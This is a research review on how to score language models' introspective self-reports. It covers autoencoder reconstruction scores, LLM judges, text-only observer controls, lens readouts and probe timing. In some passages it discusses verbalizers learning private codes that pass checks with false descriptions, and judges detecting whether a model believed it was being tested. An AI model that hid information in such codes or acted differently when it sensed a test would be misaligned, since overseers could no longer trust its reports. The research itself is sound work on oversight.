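FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

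Here h̄ is the average activation. A constant description always produces the same ĥ. The best constant estimate is h̄, which gives an FVE of 0, so constant reports get no credit even without a shuffled baseline.

For the worked example, assume that the reconstructor returns roughly the average of all the activations a report could refer to. Assume also that 70% of the variance in an orange activation comes from a part common to all fruits, 30% comes from a part unique to oranges, and the unique parts of different fruits are at right angles. "Fruit" misses only the unique part, so it scores 0.70. "Lemon" also adds the wrong unique part, which doubles the error and lowers the score to 0.40. Naming a specific fruit therefore has a higher expected score than "fruit" only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. This is a sensible rule for hedging, but it lets a description score well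 with the right theme and no details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They first trained the two parts on summaries written by another Claude model, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 and made the descriptions more useful for inferring facts such as a user's occupation. FVE measures how much of the variation in activations the reconstructions capture, but it doesn't directly measure how many of the claims are true.

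Many of the claims were false. In one test, the description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly said that the text mentioned a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the subject. During training, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several token positions.

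### Filler and private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measures what a reconstruction score depends on, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The score is a cosine rescaled with BERTScore's formula. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other trials, so it serves as a shuffled baseline. The table shows how the score changed when Dingeto altered the descriptions.

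| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Function words contribute little to the score, so this kind of filler barely raises it. The score also barely depends on most details. When Dingeto changed specific claims to false alternatives one at a time, only about 2% of 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar test on a topic known to be encoded detected only 28% of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but they consider the effect too noisy to check individual claims.

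Filler earns little credit in reconstruction, but the evidence that it is penalized is weak. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood studied cases where a user's stated opinion might have changed a model's answer. Sood added one of three sentences to the end of each description: a true one about whether this had happened, a false one, or an unrelated one of similar length. The true sentence helped reconstruction no more than the false one, and reconstruction was worse with either than with the unrelated sentence.

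Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a wrong description could pass this test. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "lemon" for orange and "orange" for lemon, the reconstructor could learn the swap and both would score perfectly.

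The reconstruction objective doesn't rule out such a private code or even require readable English. Initial training on summaries keeps the text readable, as does a penalty for moving too far from the resulting writing style. In early experiments without that initial training, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. To look for hidden codes in the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But a code that consistently stated the wrong fact could survive translation, because "lemon" would become "citron" and still stand for orange.

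Dingeto found codes of this kind in very small models trained on stories built from templates, where the true facts are known exactly. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The description put Mia at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was using the false words. This happened in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Switching reconstructors is a good test for private codes, though there is no evidence yet that large autoencoders use them.

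Quoting the source text is a simpler way to pass information to the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full version. In their other experiments, the descriptions became less useful late in training for identifying a book's historical period or the technique behind a maths answer, although reconstruction kept improving.

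No study appears to have used reconstruction to score a model's self-reports. The reconstructor could be given a self-report in place of the verbalizer's text, but it may do badly on prose unlike the descriptions it was trained on. In Dingeto's tests, the original text that produced an activation scored 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the verbalizer's description. A true self-report in the model's normal style could get a low score for the same reason.

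### Grading descriptions of features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a judge to score models' descriptions of their own features. These features were directions in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For each feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took a short label, such as "references to music", from a public database. They inserted the feature's vector into a copy of the model and trained the copy to produce the label. This task is narrower than an ordinary self-report because the model describes a vector it is given instead of its current state.

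The researchers tested the model on 1,550 features left out of training. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each description with the database label on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The instructions gave an example for each grade. "Mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2 when the label is "references to farm animals", and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the label is "references to music". In none of the examples is the description clearly broader than the label, so the judge had no guidance on cases like "fruit" for "orange". When unsure between 4 and 5, the judge was supposed to choose 5.

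Li and colleagues also used a simulator score. Another model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token in a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. A vague description such as "text" would lead to nearly the same prediction for every token, so it would score about zero. The table gives both scores out of 100.

| Source of the description | Judge | Simulator |
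|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to describe its own features | About 77 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The database label itself | 100 | 43.3 |

The second row shows that copying a neighbouring feature's label, without describing the actual feature, scores 58.5. The trained model closes a little under half of the gap between that score and 100. It also did better than a trained Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 63.9, or 74.1 after its activations were aligned with the smaller model's. These results support the idea that a model has an advantage in describing itself, but a neighbour's label is a much more demanding baseline than zero.

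The two scores rank the baselines differently. The judge scores the neighbour's label much higher than the untrained model's description, while the simulator scores the untrained model's description slightly higher. Labels from the same database probably share a style, which may lead the judge to rate them as more alike than the features are. A shuffled baseline, with labels from random features, would show how much of the judge's score comes from style alone.

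### How far to trust a judge

To check the judge, Li and colleagues showed a person 100 pairs of descriptions, each with its label, and asked which description was better or whether they were equally good. The person's choice agreed exactly with the judge's grades in 64 pairs. Giving partial credit for near-agreement raised the figure to 81.25%, and the person and the judge favored opposite descriptions in only three pairs. This is good evidence that the judge ranks descriptions sensibly, but it can't show whether the grades are too high, because a judge that raised every grade by the same amount would still rank each pair the same way.

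The researchers also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had graded 0. Only about 27% of these zeros were real failures by the model. Around 43% were due to poor database labels, 18% to features that were active too rarely to describe well, and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Correcting for the other causes would raise the model's score. But nobody examined a matching sample of high grades, which would show any undeserved credit for vague descriptions. A human check should sample from the whole range of grades.

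Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a description showed that a model believed it was being tested. The hard part was separating descriptions that referred to a test or benchmark from those that only described a task's format or subject. For questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, "a complex GPQA-style question" counted as a sign of awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. How much this shows about the judge's accuracy depends on how many descriptions were positive. If 90% were negative, a judge that marked every description negative would still agree on 90%. Reporting the judge's errors separately for positive and negative cases would avoid this problem.

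In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its grades matched their own on 22 audit reports, then kept those instructions unchanged for all the runs. They can't use agreement on those 22 reports to test the judge, just as they shouldn't test a word list on the words they used to design it.

To test a judge, Sood added a unique word to every description from a run where the user's opinion had changed the model's answer, and to no others. The judge then had to pick which of two descriptions came from such a run. Picking the one with the added word would have been right every time, but the judge's accuracy was 43.0% for one autoencoder and 70.5% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Sood stopped using the judge for the other experiments.

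This test is harder than it looks because the planted word had no connection with being influenced, and the judge could learn its meaning only by comparing many pairs. The same judge did very well when Sood added a sentence that plainly named the influence. The results mainly show that a judge can miss a statistical pattern that a simple word-counting classifier would find. Reports may therefore contain information about the state even when a judge finds none.

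### Requiring a match and a distinction

Instead of grading the report, a judge can also choose the reference from a list. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the model read an unrelated sentence while a concept was injected, and then said what word it was thinking about. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was given that answer and a list of ten words, one for the injected concept and nine chosen at random from the other concepts. It picked the word most closely related to the answer. If the model answered only "a concept", the judge would pick the right word only about 10% of the time. But if the injected concept were "orange" and the list had no other fruit, the judge would probably pick "orange" for both "fruit" and "lemon", and both answers would get full credit.

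Replacing the random words with near neighbours of the correct word fixes this. If the list contains ten fruits and the correct word is "orange", a report of "lemon" leads the judge to the wrong answer, and a report of "fruit" gives it a one in ten chance of choosing the right one. "Fruit" would get the same credit if the credit were divided among the ten fruits. A "none of these" or "can't tell" option would save the judge from having to guess.

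Having the judge choose from near neighbours isn't enough either. Suppose the state represents the fruit orange, the report is "a colour", and the other nine options are lemon, apple, banana and so on. The judge would probably pick "orange", even though the report is wrong. A separate question about whether the report correctly describes the reference would catch this.

| Report | Describes the fruit correctly? | Picked out from ten fruits? | Passes both? |
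|---|---|---|---|
| "orange" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "lemon" | No | No | No |
| "fruit" | Yes, but vaguely | One time in ten | Rarely |
| "a concept" | Yes, but emptily | One time in ten | Rarely |
| "a colour" | No | Probably | No |

Researchers should still publish the two results separately, because a pass mark alone would hide that a model can reliably report the category. They should also give each judge some reports with known answers, including vague reports and near misses, to measure its errors.

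The neighbours have to be concepts that the reference can distinguish. If the activations for orange and lemon are almost identical, a model can't be expected to tell them apart, and a wrong choice may be due more to the measurement than to the report. Li and colleagues' method of finding the most similar feature could supply the neighbours, and a probe could check that each can be separated from the right answer. No study appears to have scored self-reports this way, although all the parts of the method already exist.

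## Reports that could be written from the conversation alone

Suppose the prompt is "Which sour yellow fruit do people squeeze over fish?" The model reports that it is thinking of a lemon, and "lemon" is at the top of the readout. The report is correct, and it would be wrong for almost any other prompt, so it passes the shuffled baseline. "Lemon" is rare enough to get a large weight, and a judge could use the report to tell the right readout from readouts for other fruits. But anyone who had read only the prompt could have written the same report.

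Corrections to the word match can't detect this when every trial has a different prompt, because the text and the state then vary together.

### Privileged access

To show that a report draws on the model's internal state, researchers need evidence of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model can recover the information because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. In the paper's everyday example, people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from their faces or from what they say.

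Psychologists compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses before anyone did so with language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one experiment, participants memorized pairs of words, some of which made them more likely to give a particular answer later. For example, "ocean–moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Outsiders guessed which pairs would have an effect. Their guesses agreed closely with the participants' own, but both groups were bad at identifying which pairs had worked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants were applying general theories about what influences people. If both groups had done well, the causes would have been easy to see from outside.

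*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a sentence and then said whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it from the same sentences.

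A model has privileged access only relative to a particular observer. When nobody has altered the model's activations, the text and the weights determine them, so an outsider with the weights could run the same text through the model and measure the state directly. Song and colleagues therefore account for computation when they define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

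### Crediting only the difference

The control for this fault has four steps:

1. Save all the text that the model could see when it gave its report, including anything it had written itself.
2. Give that text to an observer without the activations, and ask for a report in the same format.
3. Score the observer's report against the same reference, using the same rule.
4. Subtract the observer's score from the model's, and credit the model only with the difference.

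The first step should include the model's own writing, because an injected concept can show up there and the model could read it. Ferrara points out that an observer who sees only the prompt can't rule out that the model did this. If the question comes before the model has written anything, the prompt is the only text to include.

The scores should also be compared trial by trial. Suppose a model and an observer each try to name the state on 100 trials:

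| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observer right | 60 | 5 |
| Observer wrong | 15 | 20 |

The model scores 75% and the observer 65%, so the model gets credit for 10 percentage points. All the evidence of an advantage comes from the 20 trials on which only one of them was right. The model was right on 15 of these and the observer on 5. If neither had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The 60 trials that both got right don't show whether the model used its state or the text.

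Subtracting an observer's score from the model's can miss access to internal states, because a model with some access may still score below an observer that interprets the prompt better. Researchers can check for this by testing whether adding the model's report improves the observer's predictions, much as Blandfort and Pawar adjusted for other models' behaviour.

### Choosing an observer

The result depends on how good the observer is. A weak observer leaves credit for things that a better reader could have inferred.

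| Observer | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | Showing that the text predicts the answer | Needs labelled examples, and may get more of them than the model did |
| Another model | Open-ended reports and predictions of behaviour | May read the text better or worse than the tested model |
| Copy of the same model | Injection experiments, with no injection in the copy | On ordinary prompts, it computes much the same state |
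| Person | Checking what an ordinary reader would infer | Slow, and may not know how models usually answer |

The copy is a good observer for injection experiments because it has the same knowledge and habits as the tested model and lacks only the injected vector. It is a poor observer for ordinary prompts because reading the same text gives it nearly the same activations, so it could be reporting on its own matching state. A tie would then be very weak evidence that the reports could be written from the conversation alone.

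Ferrara proposes that a model's self-reports should have to beat the best score among three observers: an untrained copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on other visible outputs. The experiments used only the copy, the weakest of the three. This doesn't undermine the negative result, since the models failed to beat even that observer, but a positive result would have required comparison with all three.

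### Descriptions that match the prompt

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied the control to methods in which one model, the verbalizer, answers questions about a target model's activations. The paper tested two methods on six tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The control gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

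| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token at one layer (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The activation for one token (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT, which trains the verbalizer, beat the text-only control on two of the six tasks with Llama. On athletes' sports, for example, it scored 0.84 against 0.76. But it did worse than the control on others, so these tasks as a whole can't show that a description contains information beyond the prompt.

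The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then had another model answer the questions from the reconstruction. When given activations for every token, this two-step method did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time, compared with 36% from the text alone. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and facts were both pure fantasy, neither method got anything right. The researchers then taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. LIT gave those facts as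 answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had so few possible answers.

Some of the verbalizer's failures may have occurred because the facts were hard to extract by any method. In a version with at most ten options per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Still, a self-report and a verbalizer's description could agree perfectly because both came from the prompt. Researchers who use such descriptions as a reference therefore need a text-only control for the reference as well as for the report.

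### Labels made from a model's own activations

Some tests seem to require a model to have access to its own activations, because the right answers come from them. In one, researchers measure how far each sentence's activation lies along some direction and use that measurement to sort the sentences into two groups. The model sees labeled examples, then labels new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel) shows that a classifier can label the new sentences without seeing any of the model's processing.

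A linear classifier given only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of examples. Another test used labels based on an arbitrary direction, found by training a probe on randomly shuffled labels. These labels still came from the model's activations but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

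Another test used prompts that contradict what the model knows, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Earlier researchers measured the strength of each belief inside the model, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

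| | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model, strength of its own belief | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Classifier, strength of the model's own belief | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Model, strength of the belief in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, strength of the belief in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The classifier predicted the answer from the names alone, but it could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt. The model may therefore have got its answers another way.

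Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text doesn't reveal whether there was an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that these experiments require privileged access, but question what the model is detecting. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had distinguished injections from normal trials, often labelled these as injections too. When the researchers added an answer option for a changed prompt, Llama performed near chance and usually chose "injection", while Qwen usually chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also did well on the original test and failed the new one.

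This is evidence against a specific ability to recognize injections, though the researchers accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where a change came from.

### Models predicting their own behaviour

An earlier experiment used another model as the observer, though it tested predictions of behaviour rather than reports on a current state. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict properties of their answer to a prompt, such as its second character, without writing the answer first. They trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompts.

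| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be explained simply by one model being better at prediction. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

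Binder and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" scores 80%. Before training, models did about as well as this baseline. Even after training, they did poorly on questions about longer answers, such as what they would call the hero of a story.

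The researchers suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally working out its answer and then reading off the relevant property. That would be privileged access, because other models don't have its weights. But the model wouldn't need to represent its own state as a state, and predicting itself this way doesn't show that it could describe what is going on inside it at a given moment.

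Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that, across several tasks, models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, they compared self-prediction with an average of other models, which is easier to beat than the best one.

An advantage over a different model may also come from having similar weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent self-knowledge. The feature-description experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they tested trained models on whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B, that model had a simulator score of 49.7 and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B scored only 21.1, perhaps partly because it had to learn to translate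 vectors from a different model family. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B only with Qwen would make the benefit of being the same model look much larger than it is, so a closely related model is a stricter comparison.

### Reports of injected pain

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* uses the text-only control in an injection experiment. In this November 2026 study, Ferrara added vectors for pain, sadness or fear while a model read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model answered this question twice from the same conversation, once with the vector reapplied to the task and its original answer, and once with only the text.

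The two reports chose the same category in 99.7% of trials for Llama 3.1 8B, 100% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 98.7% for a version of Qwen trained not to deny having feelings. These figures are not decisive, because the unmodified models nearly always reported that nothing had changed, and two constant reports would agree every time. A better measure is how often only the report with the vector was correct. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model, emotion, strength and question wording, with 120 trials each. This never happened in 106 of them and happened once in each of the other two.

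The state contained more information than the text. A linear probe separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy when the vector was present and 58% to 77% when it wasn't. The trained models that reported the state without error were also given identical text, so they must have used the activations.

The wording of the observer's question made a large difference. At the highest strength, when models looked back on their own altered answers without the vector applied, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. When Ferrara showed an unaltered copy the same answers and presented them as someone else's writing, the copy recognized pain in 15% to 79% of trials, depending on the model. Researchers who ask the observer about its own state can therefore greatly underestimate what the text reveals.

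Comparing reports with those of a text-only observer still doesn't catch every false success. When Ferrara kept the strongest pain vector active during the question and the report, Llama named pain 37.8% of the time, far more often than it did from the text alone. But with the same vector active, it also attributed pain to a neutral passage by someone else 38.3% of the time. The vector made Llama more likely to mention pain whether or not the question was about itself. The text-only observer had no vector, so injection experiments also need to test whether the model attributes the injected state to someone else.

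### When the text gives nothing away

Another approach is to design the task so that the text can't help the model score well. Aoki and colleagues did this in a test of whether models can control their activations. An earlier study had scored models with a probe while letting them write new sentences, so a model could raise a "morality" score just by writing about helping someone. Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and told it only its score, not how they calculated it. On sentences chosen for neutral sentiment, the probe's reading became more positive over time whether they rewarded positive readings, negative readings or neither. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. The task is hard because the model has to discover what the score measures as well as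 change it, so failure doesn't show that models have no access to their states.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences in a prompt, without changing the text, and asked the model which sentence it was. The text gave no clue to the answer, so an observer who saw only the text could expect to score 11.1%. The base version of OLMo 3 32B scored 89.6% at the best setting, so it clearly had information that the text didn't contain.

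In the same experiment, a linear probe could locate the altered sentence 98.3% of the time early in OLMo's training, when the model itself was still at chance. Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The alteration leaves an easily found trace, so a model might learn to use it without being able to report much else about its processing. Rubin and colleagues say that this limits what success at the task can show, though it doesn't rule out introspection.

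### Does using the context rule out introspection?

A model that could introspect would often give the same answer as a careful reader of the conversation. The prompt about the sour yellow fruit may well cause the model to represent a lemon, and the model could base a report of "lemon" on that representation. Similarly, a person who missed lunch can feel hungry even though a colleague could guess it. If the reader and the model do equally well, the experiment doesn't show whether the model used its internal state or the conversation.

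Some researchers would count inference from context as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report must accurately describe an internal state that helped cause it. The model's self-knowledge doesn't have to be immediate. Some philosophers also think that people learn about their own minds largely through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On either view, a report can draw on the conversation and still be introspective.

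Song and colleagues object that this is too broad. If someone wakes up, looks at a thermometer that an experimenter has used on them, and concludes that they have a fever, they have learned something true about their own body, but anyone else could have learned it the same way. Excluding such cases is more useful for scoring self-reports, because researchers want to know what they gain by asking the model instead of reading the transcript. Even under this standard, a tie between the model and a reader of the transcript isn't evidence that the model has no access to its internal states.

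| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Model beats the observer with the text held fixed | The report contains information about the alteration, though it could come from a direct push or a simple trace |
| Model beats the observer on ordinary prompts | The model has an advantage, which could be access to its state, knowledge from its weights or better reading |
| Both do well | The text is enough to answer, so the source of the report is unknown |
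| Both do badly | There is no evidence of access, and if a probe can read the state, the report is leaving information out |

Even when a model clearly outperforms an observer who sees only the text, that doesn't show how the model produced its report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector is unusually large. The rule could outperform any such observer, but few people would call it introspection.

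For ordinary states, researchers could use prompts that leave a choice open. If a prompt tells the model to think of any sport, an observer can't work out which one it chose from the text alone. But an observer who knows that models often think of soccer could still guess it, so researchers would need to give the observer examples of the model's usual choices and look for correct reports of unusual ones.

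## Errors in the measurement used as ground truth

If a prompt tells a model to think of any sport, neither an observer nor the researchers can read the model's choice in the text. The researchers have to measure it with a lens or a probe, or plant a concept themselves. If they get this step wrong, the score will be wrong however carefully they match the words and choose the observer.

### Agreement that the lens builds in

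The J-lens picks up what a model is disposed to say, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that some agreement between readouts and reports is expected "by construction". The paper's first experiments on verbal reports were meant to confirm this.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, countries or animals, and then name it in one word. They applied the lens at the token just before the name and compared how it ranked ten candidate answers with how the model's output scores ranked them. The two rankings usually correlated strongly, especially in later layers. This is unsurprising because by the last layer the lens is almost the same calculation as the output. The correlation mainly shows that the lens can detect an answer the model is about to give.

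They then tested whether the directions the lens finds matter more than others. They made concept vectors using Lindsey's method, which doesn't involve the lens, and split each into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. After rescaling all the vectors to the same size, they swapped the model's chosen item for another from the same category that had not been among its ten most likely answers.

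| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their normal values | 0% |

Some of this contrast comes from the way the vectors were split, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that reports depend on the part of the state the lens can read. If v is the lens vector for a word, a small change d to the state changes that word's score by about v · d on average. Fitting lens vectors to a concept's vector leaves a remainder roughly at right angles to the lens vectors used in the fit. If v is one of those, v · d is close to zero when d is the remainder, so the remainder should have little direct effect on the word's score. This made a low figure likely but didn't guarantee it, since the swaps were large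 and the average may not hold for a particular prompt.

The last row is even weaker evidence. In late layers, the lens vector for "Rugby" is nearly the same as the direction that makes the model say "Rugby", so holding the coordinate along that vector fixed would stop the model from saying the word, whatever would otherwise have caused it to.

### Results the lens doesn't guarantee

More informative experiments test whether a swap affects words other than the two whose vectors were swapped. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude normally answers "8". After the researchers swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6". The lens selects the "ant" vector for its effect on the word "ant", so the method doesn't guarantee that the swap will produce the right number of legs. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps in Sonnet 4.5 produced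 the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer.

They also repeated the experiment with probes made without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part of these probes changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the lens coordinates of the intermediate concept fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer 6% of the time. This is better evidence than the similar test on verbal reports, because fixing the coordinate for "spider" doesn't directly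 stop the model from saying "6".

Some effects were also selective. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The way the lens is built might explain why the model outputs "French" more often, but not this whole pattern.

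Outside researchers disagree about how far the results follow from the method's design. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that J-lens vectors may have unusually wide effects in the model simply because the lens selects for influential directions. They still consider the overall findings significant and hard to predict from the method alone.

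In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B found a "weak but positive causal effect" for verbal reports. On factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the concern about the "spider" vector is unresolved for that model. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. The evidence that the lens detects more than upcoming words is therefore strong for Claude and mixed for Qwen.

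None of these experiments scores a free-form self-report against a readout. Researchers who do that could estimate the built-in agreement by also scoring the report against the model's most likely next words at the same position. If those words match the report as well as the readout does, the lens has added no evidence. It also helps to take the readout while the model is doing a different task, as in the citrus example, where it was copying a sentence about a painting.

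The choice of lens matters for the same reason. The tuned lens, an older method, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the tuned lens was the best of three lenses at predicting the next token and the worst at recovering intermediate concepts. Of the three, it could easily agree most with a model's reports while revealing the least about the model's internal state.

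### When to measure the state

Asking a model about its state can change the state. *Don't Ask* shows this most clearly, because Martorell and Bianchi took several probe readings around each rating question. The table gives the association between a model's ratings and each reading, in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score. Each range spans the values for four concepts (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), each averaged over eight models.

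| When they read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the whole reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the next ordinary reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the answer to a question about the length of the last reply | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The reading during the answer comes after the question and covers one token, while the reading before the question covers a whole reply. The second row controls for the number of tokens, because the reading at the start of the next ordinary reply also covers only one. The weak association there suggests that the question itself, rather than the number of tokens, explains the difference.

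Probe readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When the researchers replaced the earlier reading with one taken after the rating question, the correlation fell to 0.12, so after the question the probe no longer showed most of what consecutive replies had in common. The ratings also tracked changes over a conversation poorly. Across ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings rose.

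The stronger association during the answer has at least two possible explanations. The question may lead the model to form or access a relevant state, which it then reports. Or the probe may partly be reading the rating itself, since the activations it reads and the rating come from the same pass. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge the second possibility. In their steering experiments, pushing the state along a probe direction did affect ratings, which differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average between the negative and positive pushes. But in the two models where they also tried pushes of the same size in 20 random directions, only four of the eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

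The right moment depends on what the question is about. If researchers want to know how a model was doing during a task, they should measure its state during the task. They can do this in four steps:

1. Write down which state the report should describe. "While writing your last reply" specifies a period, whereas "right now" could mean before the question or during the answer.
2. Take the main reading before asking, then put the question in a copy of the conversation, so that it can't affect later turns.
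3. Take comparison readings at the same kind of token after an ordinary message and after an unrelated question.
4. Choose the layer without looking at the reports. Martorell and Bianchi used the layer where each probe best separated 40 written texts.

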